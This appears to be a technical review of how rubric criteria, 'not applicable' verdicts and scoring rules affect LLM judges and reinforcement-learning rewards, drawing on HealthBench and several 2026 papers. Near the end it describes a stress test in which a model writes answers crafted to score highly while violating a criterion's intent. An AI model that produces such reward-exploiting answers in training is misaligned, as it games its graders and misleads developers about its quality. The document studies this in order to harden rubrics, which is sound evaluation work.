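Graders applying the criterion "The answer tells the user to go to hospital" would all pass "Call an ambulance now" and fail "Rest and drink plenty of water". They could disagree about "Go to hospital if the pain gets worse tonight", because the criterion doesn't specify whether conditional advice counts. One added clause would resolve the ambiguity. Although the criterion causes this disagreement, the variance analysis puts it in the remainder, unless answers that expose a gap in the criterion are more common for this criterion than for others.

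In an extreme case, wording could cause all the disagreement in HealthBench and the criterion's share would still be zero. This would happen if each of the 34 criteria had a phrase that was unclear for 45% of its answers, and physicians were evenly divided on how to read it. Two graders would then disagree on 22.5% of the cases under every criterion, and because that rate would be the same for all criteria, the criterion would explain nothing. Real criteria are surely not like this, but the published shares don't show how different they are.

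Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the size of the remainder to interactions between criteria and answers, noting that an answer may be ambiguous with respect to a particular criterion. This explanation is in some tension with their conclusion about better rubrics, since rewording the criterion is one way to remove such an ambiguity.

They also found that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between, which is what a missing threshold would produce. However, much of this pattern follows from measuring an answer's quality by its pass rate, since any case with a one-to-one split has a pass rate of 50% by definition. In a version that avoids some of this circularity, quality explains 3.0%.

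Disagreement was hard to predict from the text. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a model using word counts, normative language and similar features picked out the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using embeddings, long lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, did no better than guessing. These results don't rule out the wording as a cause, because a summary of a whole conversation may easily lose the difference between "go to hospital" and "go to hospital if it gets worse".

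Asking physicians to look for faults in the criteria may not catch the problem either. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria for Japan. Most of these criteria were specific to one conversation, unlike the 34 shared ones. Two physicians who had not prepared the conversation reviewed each criterion and, in the same sitting, graded one answer against it. Both physicians approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, yet they agreed on only 75.6% of 911 verdicts (kappa 0.51).

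Sixty-five criteria were flagged by at least one reviewer, often because they were unclear or combined several requirements. Even if each had produced a disagreement, they would account for fewer than a third of the roughly 222 disagreements. The rest arose under criteria both physicians had approved.

Wording may have had nothing to do with those. But two physicians can read a phrase differently without either noticing that it is unclear. The reviewers' ratings also suggest that they were poor at spotting faults. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria, and they gave the same rating to 93.7%, so they almost never both flagged a criterion and agreed on how serious its fault was.

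A direct test would change the wording of the criteria and have the same answers graded again. Hisada and colleagues did this with a model as the grader, comparing plain translations of the criteria with the adapted versions. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grading was only repeated, while average scores moved by only 0.027. Many verdicts can therefore change while the average stays nearly the same. Many of the edits changed what a criterion required, such as which emergency number to give, so the result concerns content more than clarity. Nobody has yet published the equivalent experiment with physicians and HealthBench's 34 criteria, although Han and Kim rewrote five of them for model judges.

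### Missing information in the request

The largest effect Borgohain and Mariathas found concerns uncertainty in the conversation. Physicians had tagged 711 conversations by type of uncertainty, separately from the grading. Uncertainty is reducible if it comes from missing context or unclear phrasing, and irreducible if it reflects what Borgohain and Mariathas call genuine medical ambiguity.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
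|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | baseline |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement, meaning disagreements per agreement, are about 0.39 for conversations with reducible uncertainty and 0.15 for those with none, a ratio of 2.55. The tags explain 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, which is close to the criterion's share. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless treat missing information as worth acting on and the criterion as a minor factor.

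The definition of irreducible uncertainty may explain why it had no effect on disagreement. Lyu and colleagues, who sort medical questions into the same categories, call uncertainty irreducible when resolving it requires an examination or a test. Physicians may be unable to tell from a chat whether a mole is cancerous and still agree completely that the answer should recommend having it examined. Under this definition, the result doesn't cover questions on which medical opinion is divided, and those could still produce plenty of disagreement.

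Graders can also disagree because the request leaves out information, even when the criterion is unambiguous. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child but doesn't mention the child's age or weight. One physician pictures a toddler and another a ten-year-old, so they reach different verdicts on whether the same dose meets the criterion "The answer gives a safe dose." Rewording the criterion can make the verdict independent of the missing age, for example by requiring that the answer ask for the child's weight or state the dose per kilogram.

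The difference may also come from the criteria rather than from missing information. If a conversation's category helps decide which criteria it gets, physicians graded the conversations with reducible uncertainty partly on different criteria, such as whether the answer asks for more details. The paper reports no control for the criterion in this regression. When Borgohain and Mariathas added themes, categories and similar labels to their model of verdicts, the criterion's share fell from 15.8% to 10.5%, while the variance in the remainder hardly changed, which suggests that categories and criteria do overlap.

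The second check has the same problem. On 3,230 cases with a different set of tags, physicians disagreed 35.3% of the time when the conversation lacked context and 25.8% when it had enough (odds ratio 1.56). The difference is in the expected direction, but 25.8% is nearly double the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty, even though neither group should be missing information. The averages match two different HealthBench themes, one about hedging (expressing suitable doubt) and one about seeking context. Something besides missing information must account for the gap between the two groups, and the criteria are an obvious candidate.

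A fairer comparison would hold the criterion fixed and vary only the completeness of the request. The existing data might allow a few such comparisons, because the 34 criteria have only 30 distinct texts. One text appears three times and two appear twice, possibly because the same requirement applies to several categories of conversation.

Borgohain and Mariathas recommend filling in the information missing from the conversations, and for some conversations there is little alternative. Linzmayer and colleagues discarded 68 of HealthBench's emergency conversations before their panel began because they had too little clinical detail to judge urgency. One consisted only of "infant crying 2 hours". But one HealthBench theme, described in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, tests whether a model notices missing information and asks for it. Filling in those conversations would remove what the theme is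 meant to test, so their criteria have to specify what a good answer does when the user has left something out.

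## Letting the judge answer that a criterion does not apply

Physicians decided in advance which of HealthBench's 34 shared criteria applied to a conversation. When nobody does this, or nobody can, the judge decides whether a criterion applies. The verdicts allowed by the prompt determine whether anyone else can see that decision.

### Prompts with only two verdicts

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built a collection of about 110,000 requests with rubrics and trained models on it. Their judge returns a written explanation and a field called "criteria_met", which is either true or false. Under the judge's prompt, a criterion with several parts is met only if the answer satisfies all of them, but an answer can leave out some of the examples that a criterion lists after "such as". For a criterion that describes a fault, "true" means that the answer has the fault. The prompt has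 no rule for a criterion whose condition doesn't hold.

Under the earlier criterion "If the answer recommends a medicine, it states the dose", a judge could therefore return either value for the headache answer, which recommends only rest and water. The explanation may show why, but only the true-or-false value enters the reward. Li and colleagues argue that binary verdicts make it simpler to assign credit and keep training stable. A third verdict would complicate the reward, but without it the judge still has to decide whether the criterion applies, and may decide differently for each answer. The true-or-false value doesn't show that decision.

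The RuACT prompt described earlier also allows only two verdicts, as do two of the grading prompts that *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses in training models on medical questions.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, treat pass-or-fail verdicts as general practice and criticize them for hiding how sure the judge is. They put each criterion to the judge in six paraphrased prompts and give the criterion less weight if the verdict varies. This could partly make up for a missing "does not apply" option. If the judge passes the headache answer under some paraphrases and fails it under others, the dose criterion would count for less. But if the judge gives a vacuous pass all six times, the verdict looks certain and the criterion keeps a high weight.

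### Deciding before the judge sees the criterion

When whether a criterion applies depends on a fact in the request, the rubric's author can settle the matter before the judge grades anything. Fan and Yoon do this with pairs of requests that differ in one fact, such as the patient's age. A model compares the rubrics for the two versions and labels every criterion. DROPPED marks a requirement that no longer applies after the fact changes, and ADDED marks a new one. Other labels cover criteria that stay the same, need a different answer or change in importance. The judge then grades each answer against the rubric for that version of the request, so dropped criteria are absent when it grades answers to the changed version.

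Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, which compares answers from models given a role, such as cardiologist, with answers to the same task from models given none. The criterion "Reflects the perspective of the assigned role" makes no sense for an answer written without a role. They therefore write the content criteria from a version of the request that mentions no role and apply them to both kinds of answer. They write the style criteria from the version with the role and apply them only to answers from models given one.

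As a result, the study reports only a score for style, not a difference between the two conditions. This limitation is reasonable, because if the researchers had applied the style items to every answer and counted them as failed for answers without a role, assigning a role would have seemed to improve style by definition.

Neither method helps with the medicine criterion, whose condition depends on what the model writes.

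### Missing evidence is not the same as inapplicability

A third verdict helps only if its definition covers criteria that do not apply. For yes-or-no criteria, Autorubric's CANNOT_ASSESS is meant for missing attachments or garbled text, and the prompt tells the judge to use it rarely. For criteria with more than two options, the toolkit automatically adds a "not applicable" option, but the default prompt defines it the same way, with the same examples. The prompt also tells the judge not to choose it merely because no other option fits the answer well. Read literally, neither definition covers the headache answer.

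He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, keep the two cases apart. Their task is to check patients' records against the entry conditions of clinical trials. It resembles rubric grading, with a medical record in place of the answer. The models choose among four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MET | The condition holds for the patient |
| NOT_MET | The condition does not hold |
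| INSUFFICIENT | The record lacks information needed to decide |
| NOT_APPLICABLE | The condition does not apply to this patient or situation |

The last two labels call for different actions. A clinic can order a missing blood test, but it has nothing to look up when a condition doesn't apply. In rubric grading, an unreadable attachment is a reason to repair the data and grade again, while the headache answer only needs a scoring rule.

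Having separate labels for "not met" and "not applicable" doesn't settle which one fits a given case. One trial excluded patients on reproductive grounds, and the reference label for a record describing an older adult was NOT_APPLICABLE. He and colleagues tested two models, each with one condition at a time and with several together, and all four runs returned NOT_MET. Neither label would exclude the patient, so the disagreement has no practical effect here. He and colleagues attribute it partly to annotation policy. They tell the models to reserve NOT_APPLICABLE for "genuine non-applicability", which leaves unclear whether this case qualifies.

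Such cases also have little effect on accuracy, because only 36 of the 774 test conditions in this collection had NOT_APPLICABLE as the reference label. A model that never used that label could still be 95% accurate. Macro F1, averaged here over four labels, is more sensitive, because a model that misses one label completely can score at most 0.75.

Models don't always use an extra label when it applies. In a second collection, the reference label was INSUFFICIENT for 142 of 322 questions. Qwen Flash, a general language model, gave a definite verdict on 128 of those 142. JEV, a model that assigns a probability to each permitted option instead of writing text, did so on 62 when it received the questions one at a time.

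The format of the request may matter too. In a third collection, Qwen Flash correctly labeled 12 of 30 INSUFFICIENT cases when it was given one question at a time, and 25 when it was given all the questions about a record together, with the same label definitions. All 30 cases came from one recurring question about heart function, and each setting ran only once, so part of the increase could be chance.

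### A test on 100 chatbot conversations

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a "not applicable" option on CHARM-100, their dataset of 100 short chatbot conversations with six criteria. A language model wrote the conversations and assigned the reference labels. One criterion, specificity, rates how concrete an answer is on four levels, from very vague to very specific. Whether it applies depends on the user's request, and graders can choose N/A when the request doesn't call for concrete recommendations, such as when the user asks for a definition or poses a philosophical question.

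Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, chose N/A for 16 conversations. The reference had 9, and 6 were in common.

| | Reference: N/A | Reference: a rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: N/A | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Judge: a rating | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The two agree on whether the criterion applies in 87 of the 100 conversations. At these rates, they would agree by chance in 0.16 × 0.09 + 0.84 × 0.91 = 77.9% of conversations. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.870 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) = 0.412.

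A judge that never answered N/A would have agreed with the reference on 91 conversations, four more than the real judge, but its kappa would have been 0. Choosing a judge by raw agreement would therefore favor one that ignores the option.

Ten of the judge's 16 N/A verdicts disagreed with the reference labels. The judge may have made errors, or the boundary may be unclear. A second round of annotation, done without access to the reference labels, covered 50 of the conversations and assigned N/A to the same three as the reference. On the other 47, the two sets of specificity ratings had a kappa of only 0.57, even with a version that penalizes near misses less. This suggests that whether the criterion applied was clearer than how specific the answer was, which points to error by the judge. Three cases are very few, though, and the dataset deliberately includes questions on the border between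 definition and advice. Because the labels are synthetic, the test also provides little evidence about agreement with experts.

Rao and Callison-Burch calculate the published accuracy for specificity only on the 81 conversations that both the judge and the reference rated, so a wrong N/A doesn't lower it. A wrong N/A can still change an answer's score, because the toolkit removes the criterion from the answer's total whenever the judge chooses N/A. Specificity carries 6 of the rubric's 43 points, so the change is at most 0.14.

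In this test and in the clinical-trial study, the model chose among all the labels in one step, so neither can show if judges do better when they first decide whether a criterion applies. A direct comparison would have the same judge grade the same answers twice. The first time, it would choose among "met", "not met" and "does not apply". The second time, it would decide whether the condition holds and, if so, whether the answer meets the requirement. Experts would also need to answer both questions, so that a gain in accuracy on one could not hide a loss on the other.

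The effect of the extra step depends on whether the condition is about the request or the answer. If it is about the request, the judge can decide once for all 16 answers in a training group, and a "no" saves 16 gradings. If it is about the answer, the judge has to decide 16 times, and each time it wrongly says "no", it doesn't check whether that answer meets the demand.

### Four ways to score the verdict

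Once a judge can answer that a criterion doesn't apply, someone has to decide what the answer is worth. Rao and Callison-Burch score an answer as follows:

score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₖwₖ) / W₊

Here v is the verdict (1 or 0, or a value in between for criteria with several levels), w is the weight, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. As in HealthBench, faults have negative weights. The toolkit limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Both sums cover only the criteria that remain after the toolkit has dealt with CANNOT_ASSESS and N/A verdicts, for which it has four strategies:

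- SKIP, the default, removes the criterion from both sums.
- FAIL treats the criterion as failed.
- PARTIAL gives a fraction of the credit, which is one half in the example that comes with the toolkit.
- ZERO appears in the list, but Rao and Callison-Burch don't define it.

Judging by its name, ZERO probably sets v to 0, which would be the same as FAIL for a criterion with a positive weight. The two might differ for a fault, which has a negative weight. A value of 0 means no penalty, while a strict reading of "failed" could mean that the answer receives the penalty, so the behavior of either strategy is worth checking before using it on a rubric with negative weights. PARTIAL with full credit would act as a vacuous pass on a positive criterion, though no strategy has that name.

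Suppose a rubric for the headache question has three criteria. An answer should say when to see a doctor (5 points), state the dose if it recommends a medicine (3 points), and ask how long the headache has lasted (2 points). The answer that recommends rest and water says when to see a doctor but doesn't ask about the duration.

| Treatment of the dose criterion | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
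| Vacuous pass | (5 + 3) / 10 | 0.80 |
| SKIP | 5 / 7 | 0.71 |
| PARTIAL, half credit | (5 + 1.5) / 10 | 0.65 |
| FAIL, or "not met" | 5 / 10 | 0.50 |

These differences can decide whether an answer enters a training set. In one of their two training methods, Li and colleagues have a model write six answers to a request and keep the highest-scoring one if it scores above 0.6. Otherwise they discard the request. If the headache answer were the best of the six, it would enter the training set under three of these treatments, but under FAIL they would discard the request.

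SKIP lets the judge grade each answer only on the criteria that apply to it, so scores in the same table can rest on different criteria. A model that often recommends medicines has to pass the dose criterion each time, while a cautious model rarely does. Reporting how many points the judge skipped for each model would at least make this difference visible.

SKIP can also produce odd scores when a rubric's positive criteria all share one condition. Suppose the rubric has only the dose criterion and a penalty for telling the user to ignore a severe headache. For the answer with rest and water, SKIP removes the dose criterion and leaves no positive weight. Autorubric then uses its formula for rubrics with only penalties, which starts at 1 and subtracts points for each fault. The answer doesn't incur the penalty, so it scores 1. If the rubric had no penalty, no criteria would remain, and the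 same answer would score 0. Few rubrics are that short, but a generic rubric for prescriptions could lose all its positive criteria when an answer prescribes nothing.

### What the choice does to training

The effects in this part follow from the scoring rules by arithmetic. They are a derivation and not the result of an experiment.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. It compares a group of answers to the same request by their advantage, which measures how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average. Fan and Yoon give the formula as:

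advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Only differences within the group count, so a bonus that every answer receives has no effect.

**A condition in the request.** In this example, the dose criterion becomes "If the user asks about a child, the answer gives a child's dose", still worth 3 points. The user is an adult asking about their own dose, so the criterion applies to none of the answers. The table shows the rewards of three answers under three treatments of the criterion.

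| Answer | Counted as met | Counted as not met | Skipped | Advantage in each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Asks how long the headache has lasted | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 | −1.06 |
| Does both | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Compared with counting the criterion as "not met", counting it as met adds 0.30 to every reward, and subtracting the average removes this constant. Skipping the criterion multiplies every reward by 10/7, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that. The choice among these options therefore makes no difference as long as the judge treats every answer alike.

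The cancellation happens only if the method divides by the standard deviation. In a variant of GRPO that doesn't, skipping would make the updates 10/7 as large. The group also has to contain answers to only one request, whereas Fan and Yoon put the answers to both versions of a request into one group. If a criterion applied to only one version and the judge passed it vacuously on the other, every answer to the other version would gain points that answers to the first had to earn. Fan and Yoon avoid this by dropping the criterion from the rubric where it doesn't apply. But the two halves of the group are then graded on different rubrics, so the half with the easier rubric can still score higher.

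The original dose criterion depends on whether the answer recommends a medicine, which the model can decide. Suppose the model's answers always say when to see a doctor and never ask about the duration. An answer that recommends a medicine then scores 0.80 with the dose and 0.50 without it. If the model includes the dose with probability p, recommending a medicine scores 0.50 + 0.30p on average. Recommending a medicine therefore raises its average score only if p is high enough for this value to exceed the score for recommending nothing.

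| Treatment when the answer recommends no medicine | Reward for recommending none | Recommending pays if the dose is there more than |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous pass | 0.80 | 100% of the time (never) |
| SKIP | 0.71 | 71% of the time |
| PARTIAL, half credit | 0.65 | 50% of the time |
| FAIL, or "not met" | 0.50 | 0% of the time |

A vacuous pass and FAIL thus produce the two opposite incentives described earlier. The threshold for SKIP lies between theirs and equals the share of the remaining points that the answer earns, here 5 out of 7. If an answer earns all the remaining points, the threshold is 100%, so for the best answers SKIP discourages recommendations as much as a vacuous pass does.

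A penalty that does not apply has the same effect as a vacuous pass. One of the prompts in Li and colleagues generates rubrics made up entirely of faults, and an answer loses points only for the faults it contains. Under "Penalize if the answer recommends a medicine without a dose", an answer that recommends no medicine loses no points, just like one that recommends a medicine and gives the dose.

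None of these ways of scoring an inapplicable criterion takes account of whether the patient needs a medicine, but a separate criterion can. If recommending a medicine earns 2 points when the patient needs one, the threshold under a vacuous pass falls from 100% to 33%. With 3 points or more, it falls to zero. Adding such a criterion is usually better than looking for a way of scoring the inapplicable case that happens to produce the right amount of caution.

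The effect of a condition in the request cancels out only if the judge gives every answer the same verdict on it. Suppose eight answers to the adult's question are equally good, but the judge marks the criterion about children as "met" for four and "not met" for the other four. The first four get a reward of 0.80 and an advantage of about +0.94, while the others get a reward of 0.50 and an advantage of about −0.94. With consistent verdicts, all eight rewards would be equal and every advantage would be 0, so the model would correctly learn nothing from the group.

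Giving the criterion a small weight doesn't help in this case. If it were worth 0.3 points instead of 3, the rewards would be closer together, but dividing by their smaller standard deviation would produce the same advantages. The noise matters less when the answers also differ in other ways, and it tends to average out over many groups if it is unrelated to what the answers contain. But a judge might give a vacuous pass more readily to an answer that mentions children in passing, and training would then reward mentioning children.

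Developers can measure this kind of inconsistency without experts, because a condition in the request either holds for every answer to that request or for none. If a judge marks a criterion "does not apply" for some of the answers and grades it for others, at least one of those decisions is wrong. This check can't detect a judge that makes the same wrong decision for every answer. Making the decision once per request and reusing it removes the inconsistency, but a wrong decision then affects every answer to that request.

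### Vacuous Credit is a different fault

Fan and Yoon use the similar-sounding term Vacuous Credit for cases where a judge credits an answer for something it doesn't contain. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent (a tube that keeps an artery open) and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

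The verdict is an error because that criterion applies and the answer fails it. A vacuous pass is a convention for a criterion that places no requirement on the answer.

Fan and Yoon used a deletion test to measure how common the error is. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 remove the content that satisfied a particular criterion, leaving the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. As a control, they removed general remarks and kept the required content, and the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively.

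Conditional criteria could account for some of the credit that survived. If an edit removes both the dose and the recommendation of the medicine, a verdict of "met" on the dose criterion is defensible as a vacuous pass. Fan and Yoon define Vacuous Credit for criteria that require information or an action, but they don't separate out criteria that require it only under a condition. Such criteria seem unlikely to explain most of an 82% rate, but the test can't distinguish defensible passes from mistaken ones.

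Their remedy can also create a problem for conditional criteria. The judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the final one. In the stent example, the answer doesn't ask where the patient lives, so the second score is 0 and the answer loses the credit. But for the headache answer, a judge might give 1 for satisfaction because the answer broke no rule, and 0 for content because it contains no dose, which would turn a vacuous pass into a fail.

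When a criterion depends on a condition in the request, Fan and Yoon drop it before grading if the condition isn't met. Other criteria depend on a condition in the answer, such as one that checks for the required dose if the answer recommends a medicine. If the answer recommends no medicine, the result depends on whether the judge still considers a dose "required". If the judge first recorded whether the answer recommends a medicine, it could then check for a missing dose only in answers that do.

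## Writing the condition into the criterion

A judge that should check for a medicine before looking for a dose needs an instruction to do so, and the criterion is the obvious place for it. This matters most for criteria that developers reuse across many requests, because nobody has removed the ones that don't apply to a particular request. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) collect such criteria, audit them and then edit the wording.

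### How criteria lose their conditions

Their method starts with pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair recorded as preferred. A model lists how the two answers differ and phrases each difference as a general criterion. Further rounds merge similar criteria. For UltraFeedback, one of the four collections of pairs they use, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to a rubric of about 20.

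Generalizing a criterion can remove the condition that made it sensible. One UltraFeedback criterion requires exactly three bullet points under each category, which presumably suited a request for that layout but suits very few others. Another criterion, from a collection of expert users' requests, requires a valid block of code without the condition that the user wanted code.

Without their conditions, criteria can also contradict each other. In the set from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm, one criterion requires the answer to ask for clarification when the request is ambiguous, and another requires it to resolve the request without asking for further input. No answer to an ambiguous request can meet both, but checking the criteria one at a time won't reveal the conflict. Adding "if the request is clear" to the second criterion would remove it.

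### What the scope check asks

The audit looks at one criterion at a time. Three models vote on whether it has each of five properties, including "unambiguous scope", and the criterion gets a point for each property that wins a majority.

In the body of the paper, unambiguous scope means that it is clear when the criterion applies. The prompt defines it differently, as whether different judges would apply the criterion consistently and whether the line between adherence and violation is well defined. The code criterion could easily pass under the prompt's definition, because any judge can tell a working block of code from a missing one, but it still doesn't specify what to record for a question about cooking.

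Roy and colleagues report only the total out of five, without a separate result for scope. The total predicts agreement among judges poorly across the six sources of criteria they audit. Criteria from a method called AutoRule have the lowest total, 2.12, but their alpha of 0.51 is higher than the 0.36 for criteria from CritiQ, which score 4.40.

### How often a criterion applies

A separate test measures applicability by giving a model one criterion and one request, without any answer, and having it classify, "yes" or "no", whether a judge could meaningfully score a response to that request on that criterion. The applicability rate is the share of a rubric's criteria that get a "yes" for a request, averaged over all requests. If 12 of a rubric's 20 criteria apply to one request and 8 apply to another, the rate over those two requests is the average of 60% and 40%, or 50%.

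The table gives the rates for criteria derived from or for UltraFeedback, first on its own requests and then on those of another collection.

| Source | Criteria | Rate on UltraFeedback | Rate elsewhere | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4 | 82% | 88% | Helpfulness |
| CritiQ | 9 | 75% | 74% | Coherence |
| Inverse CAI | 4 | 63% | 68% | Gives a more detailed explanation |
| Roy and colleagues, before repair | 20 | 58% | 50% | Bases all claims on evidence |
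| AutoRule | 25 | 40% | 36% | Cites authoritative sources |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | 1% | Converts pounds to ounces correctly |

AgentEval's four criteria are helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance. They apply almost everywhere because they are so vague, and a judge has to decide what "helpful" means each time. Auto-Rubric's criteria are more specific. The one about pounds and ounces leaves little room for interpretation, but on average fewer than one of the 20 criteria applies to a given request. So an author who rewrites a conditional criterion to apply everywhere often makes it vague.

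AgentEval's vague criteria nevertheless have the highest agreement among judges, with an alpha of 0.58. Judges could agree this much without understanding "helpful" in the same way. Scores on the four criteria tend to rise and fall together more than scores on criteria from any other source, so the judges may partly be recording one overall impression four times.

Low applicability also distorts the agreement figures, which come from judges comparing two answers on a scale from 0 (the first is much worse) to 10 (the first is much better). The scale has no value for "does not apply", so the nearest substitute is 5, for equal. On UltraFeedback, Auto-Rubric's criteria produce the most stable verdicts when one judge repeats the comparison, but the lowest alpha between judges, 0.24. Both results would follow if the judges mostly answered 5. Each judge's verdict would rarely change, and agreement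 on the most common verdict adds little to alpha because alpha corrects for chance.

The applicability test covers only conditions in the request. Given the dose criterion and a question about a mild headache, the model should output "yes", because some answers would recommend a medicine. The criterion would then count as applicable even to the answer that recommends only rest and water. The 82% and 3% also come from one model's judgments, which Roy and colleagues did not compare with human judgments.

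### Leaving the choice to the judge

In the test of whether a rubric helps to predict preferences, the judge sees two answers and the whole rubric, but none of these yes-or-no decisions, and picks the better answer. The prompt includes a warning that some criteria may not apply and leaves the judge to weigh the ones that matter. The judge outputs only its choice, so a developer can't tell which criteria it set aside. In a second version of the test, the judge scores every criterion before choosing.

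Having the rubric did not make judges better at matching the recorded preference. Roy and colleagues tested three judges with both versions, and five of the six combinations have a usable no-rubric result. In those five, judges matched the preference 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 65.1% with the criteria as first collected. With only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher, they matched it 68.5% of the time.

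This selection, one of the paper's two repairs, raised accuracy over all six combinations from 65.0% to 68.6%. Most of the gain comes from UltraFeedback, where it averages about 10.5 points, compared with 1.4 on the other three collections. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, so the judges there came to agree more with another model. Agreement with people improved much less, and agreement among the judges (alpha) fell from 0.531 to 0.499.

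On UltraFeedback, selection also lowered the applicability rate from 58% to 34%, which means the average remaining criterion applies less often. The judges' improvement therefore can't come from having fewer misleading criteria that don't apply, such as the one about three bullet points.

### Adding a gate

In the other repair, a model receives examples of a criterion's failures and proposes edits to its text, which must be of seven permitted kinds. One kind is an applicability gate, a sentence that states when the criterion applies and what to record otherwise. In the paper's example, a criterion requires complete executable code, and the edit adds "Score 0 if the prompt does not request code" before that requirement.

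The wording of a gate can be as ambiguous as the criterion it controls. A longer example extends the gate to requests for "code or a code modification". Without "or a code modification", a judge might decide that a user who pastes in a broken program and asks for a correction hasn't requested code.

The gate also has to specify the right verdict. "Score 0" is the FAIL treatment described earlier. It does no harm when a judge compares answers to a single request to which the code criterion doesn't apply, but it would penalize the headache answer under the dose criterion. A safer gate for that criterion would be "Record 'does not apply' if the answer recommends no medicine", provided the judge's form allows that verdict.

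The printed gate also conflicts with the scale for comparing answers, on which 0 means that the first answer is much worse. On a request about cooking, a judge that follows the gate literally would declare the second answer the clear winner, while one that follows the gate's purpose would record 5. If the edited criteria went into that prompt as printed, the gate's instruction may cause some of the disagreement that remains after the repair. If all the judges took the instruction literally, they would agree on a meaningless verdict.

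Roy and colleagues allow at most one gate per criterion. The whole criterion can't exceed 150 words, and its main definition can't exceed 60 words or contain nested conditions. These limits keep criteria simple, but some requirements have two conditions. For "If the answer recommends a medicine and the patient is a child, it states the dose by weight", the author would have to put both conditions in one gate or settle the patient's age when choosing the criteria.

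The method accepts an edit only if it passes a test on held-out examples. The edited criterion must be harder to exploit, and its reliability must not fall by more than a chosen tolerance. The full procedure also limits how much worse the criterion can become at predicting preferences. If no edit passes, the criterion stays unchanged.

### What the edits achieved

The Verified Fool Rate measures how easily answers can exploit a criterion. One model writes answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. The judge scores them, and another model decides whether the high-scoring ones are real violations. The rate is the share of attempts that score highly and are confirmed as violations.

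| Criteria | Verified Fool Rate | Alpha among judges | Accuracy on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Edited, no loss of reliability allowed | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Edited, any loss allowed | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The edits made the criteria harder to exploit and did not change agreement with recorded preferences. Alpha fell slightly on all four collections, even in the version that allowed no loss, because the limit applied only to the development examples, not the final measurement.

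The model that confirms violations makes mistakes. Three people labeled 42 high-scoring answers, and by majority vote 16 of the 22 the model had flagged were real violations. The model missed 3 others. The edited rubrics also have 18 criteria instead of 20, so the two missing criteria could account for some of the improvement.

Not all of the 10.4-point drop can be attributed to gates, because the edits also include caps on the score, lists of things not to reward and splits of compound criteria. The printed examples of finished edits combine several kinds. The procedure measures each kind of edit alone to predict which combinations will work, but Roy and colleagues publish only the results for the edited rubrics as a whole.

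Even a separate result for gates would need careful interpretation. Suppose a criterion about code applies to 60% of requests, and attacks succeed on 46% of requests whether or not it applies. A gate that always gives 0 when the criterion doesn't apply would cut the overall success rate to about 28%. This would be a useful improvement, but it would come entirely from no longer giving high scores for code nobody requested. The judge would be no better at detecting bad answers to requests for code.

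### Choosing criteria outside the text

A developer can also keep each criterion short and use a separate step to choose which ones apply. *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health advice, arranged as a tree from broad topics to single checks. For each request, a model follows only the branches that seem relevant to the question and the user's health data. It uses a lower bar for relevance in emergencies, to miss fewer important checks. The score excludes any criteria the model doesn't select.

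The system's verdicts agreed with those of six experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an existing judge that grades against general principles. The two systems differ in their criteria as well as in how they select them, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. The model selects criteria based on the request and the user's data, not the answer, so the dose criterion would still need to say that it applies only when the answer recommends a medicine.

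### Grading only what has been triggered

A grader has to recognize when a condition holds, whether it is in a gate or elsewhere. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes judges state this decision. Its 318 simulated customer-service conversations come with rules, some of which apply only in certain situations, such as a rule to transfer customers who ask for a human agent. For each of the service agent's turns, the judge names the rule that applies and says whether the agent broke it.

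GPT-5 got both parts right on about 92% of turns that broke no rule. It caught 78% to 84% of violations, depending on the industry, including those where it named the wrong rule. It judged every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations, which average nearly 17 turns. The figures don't measure performance on triggered rules alone because they also include standing rules and step-by-step procedures. They don't measure agreement with experts either, because the reference labels come from the simulation.

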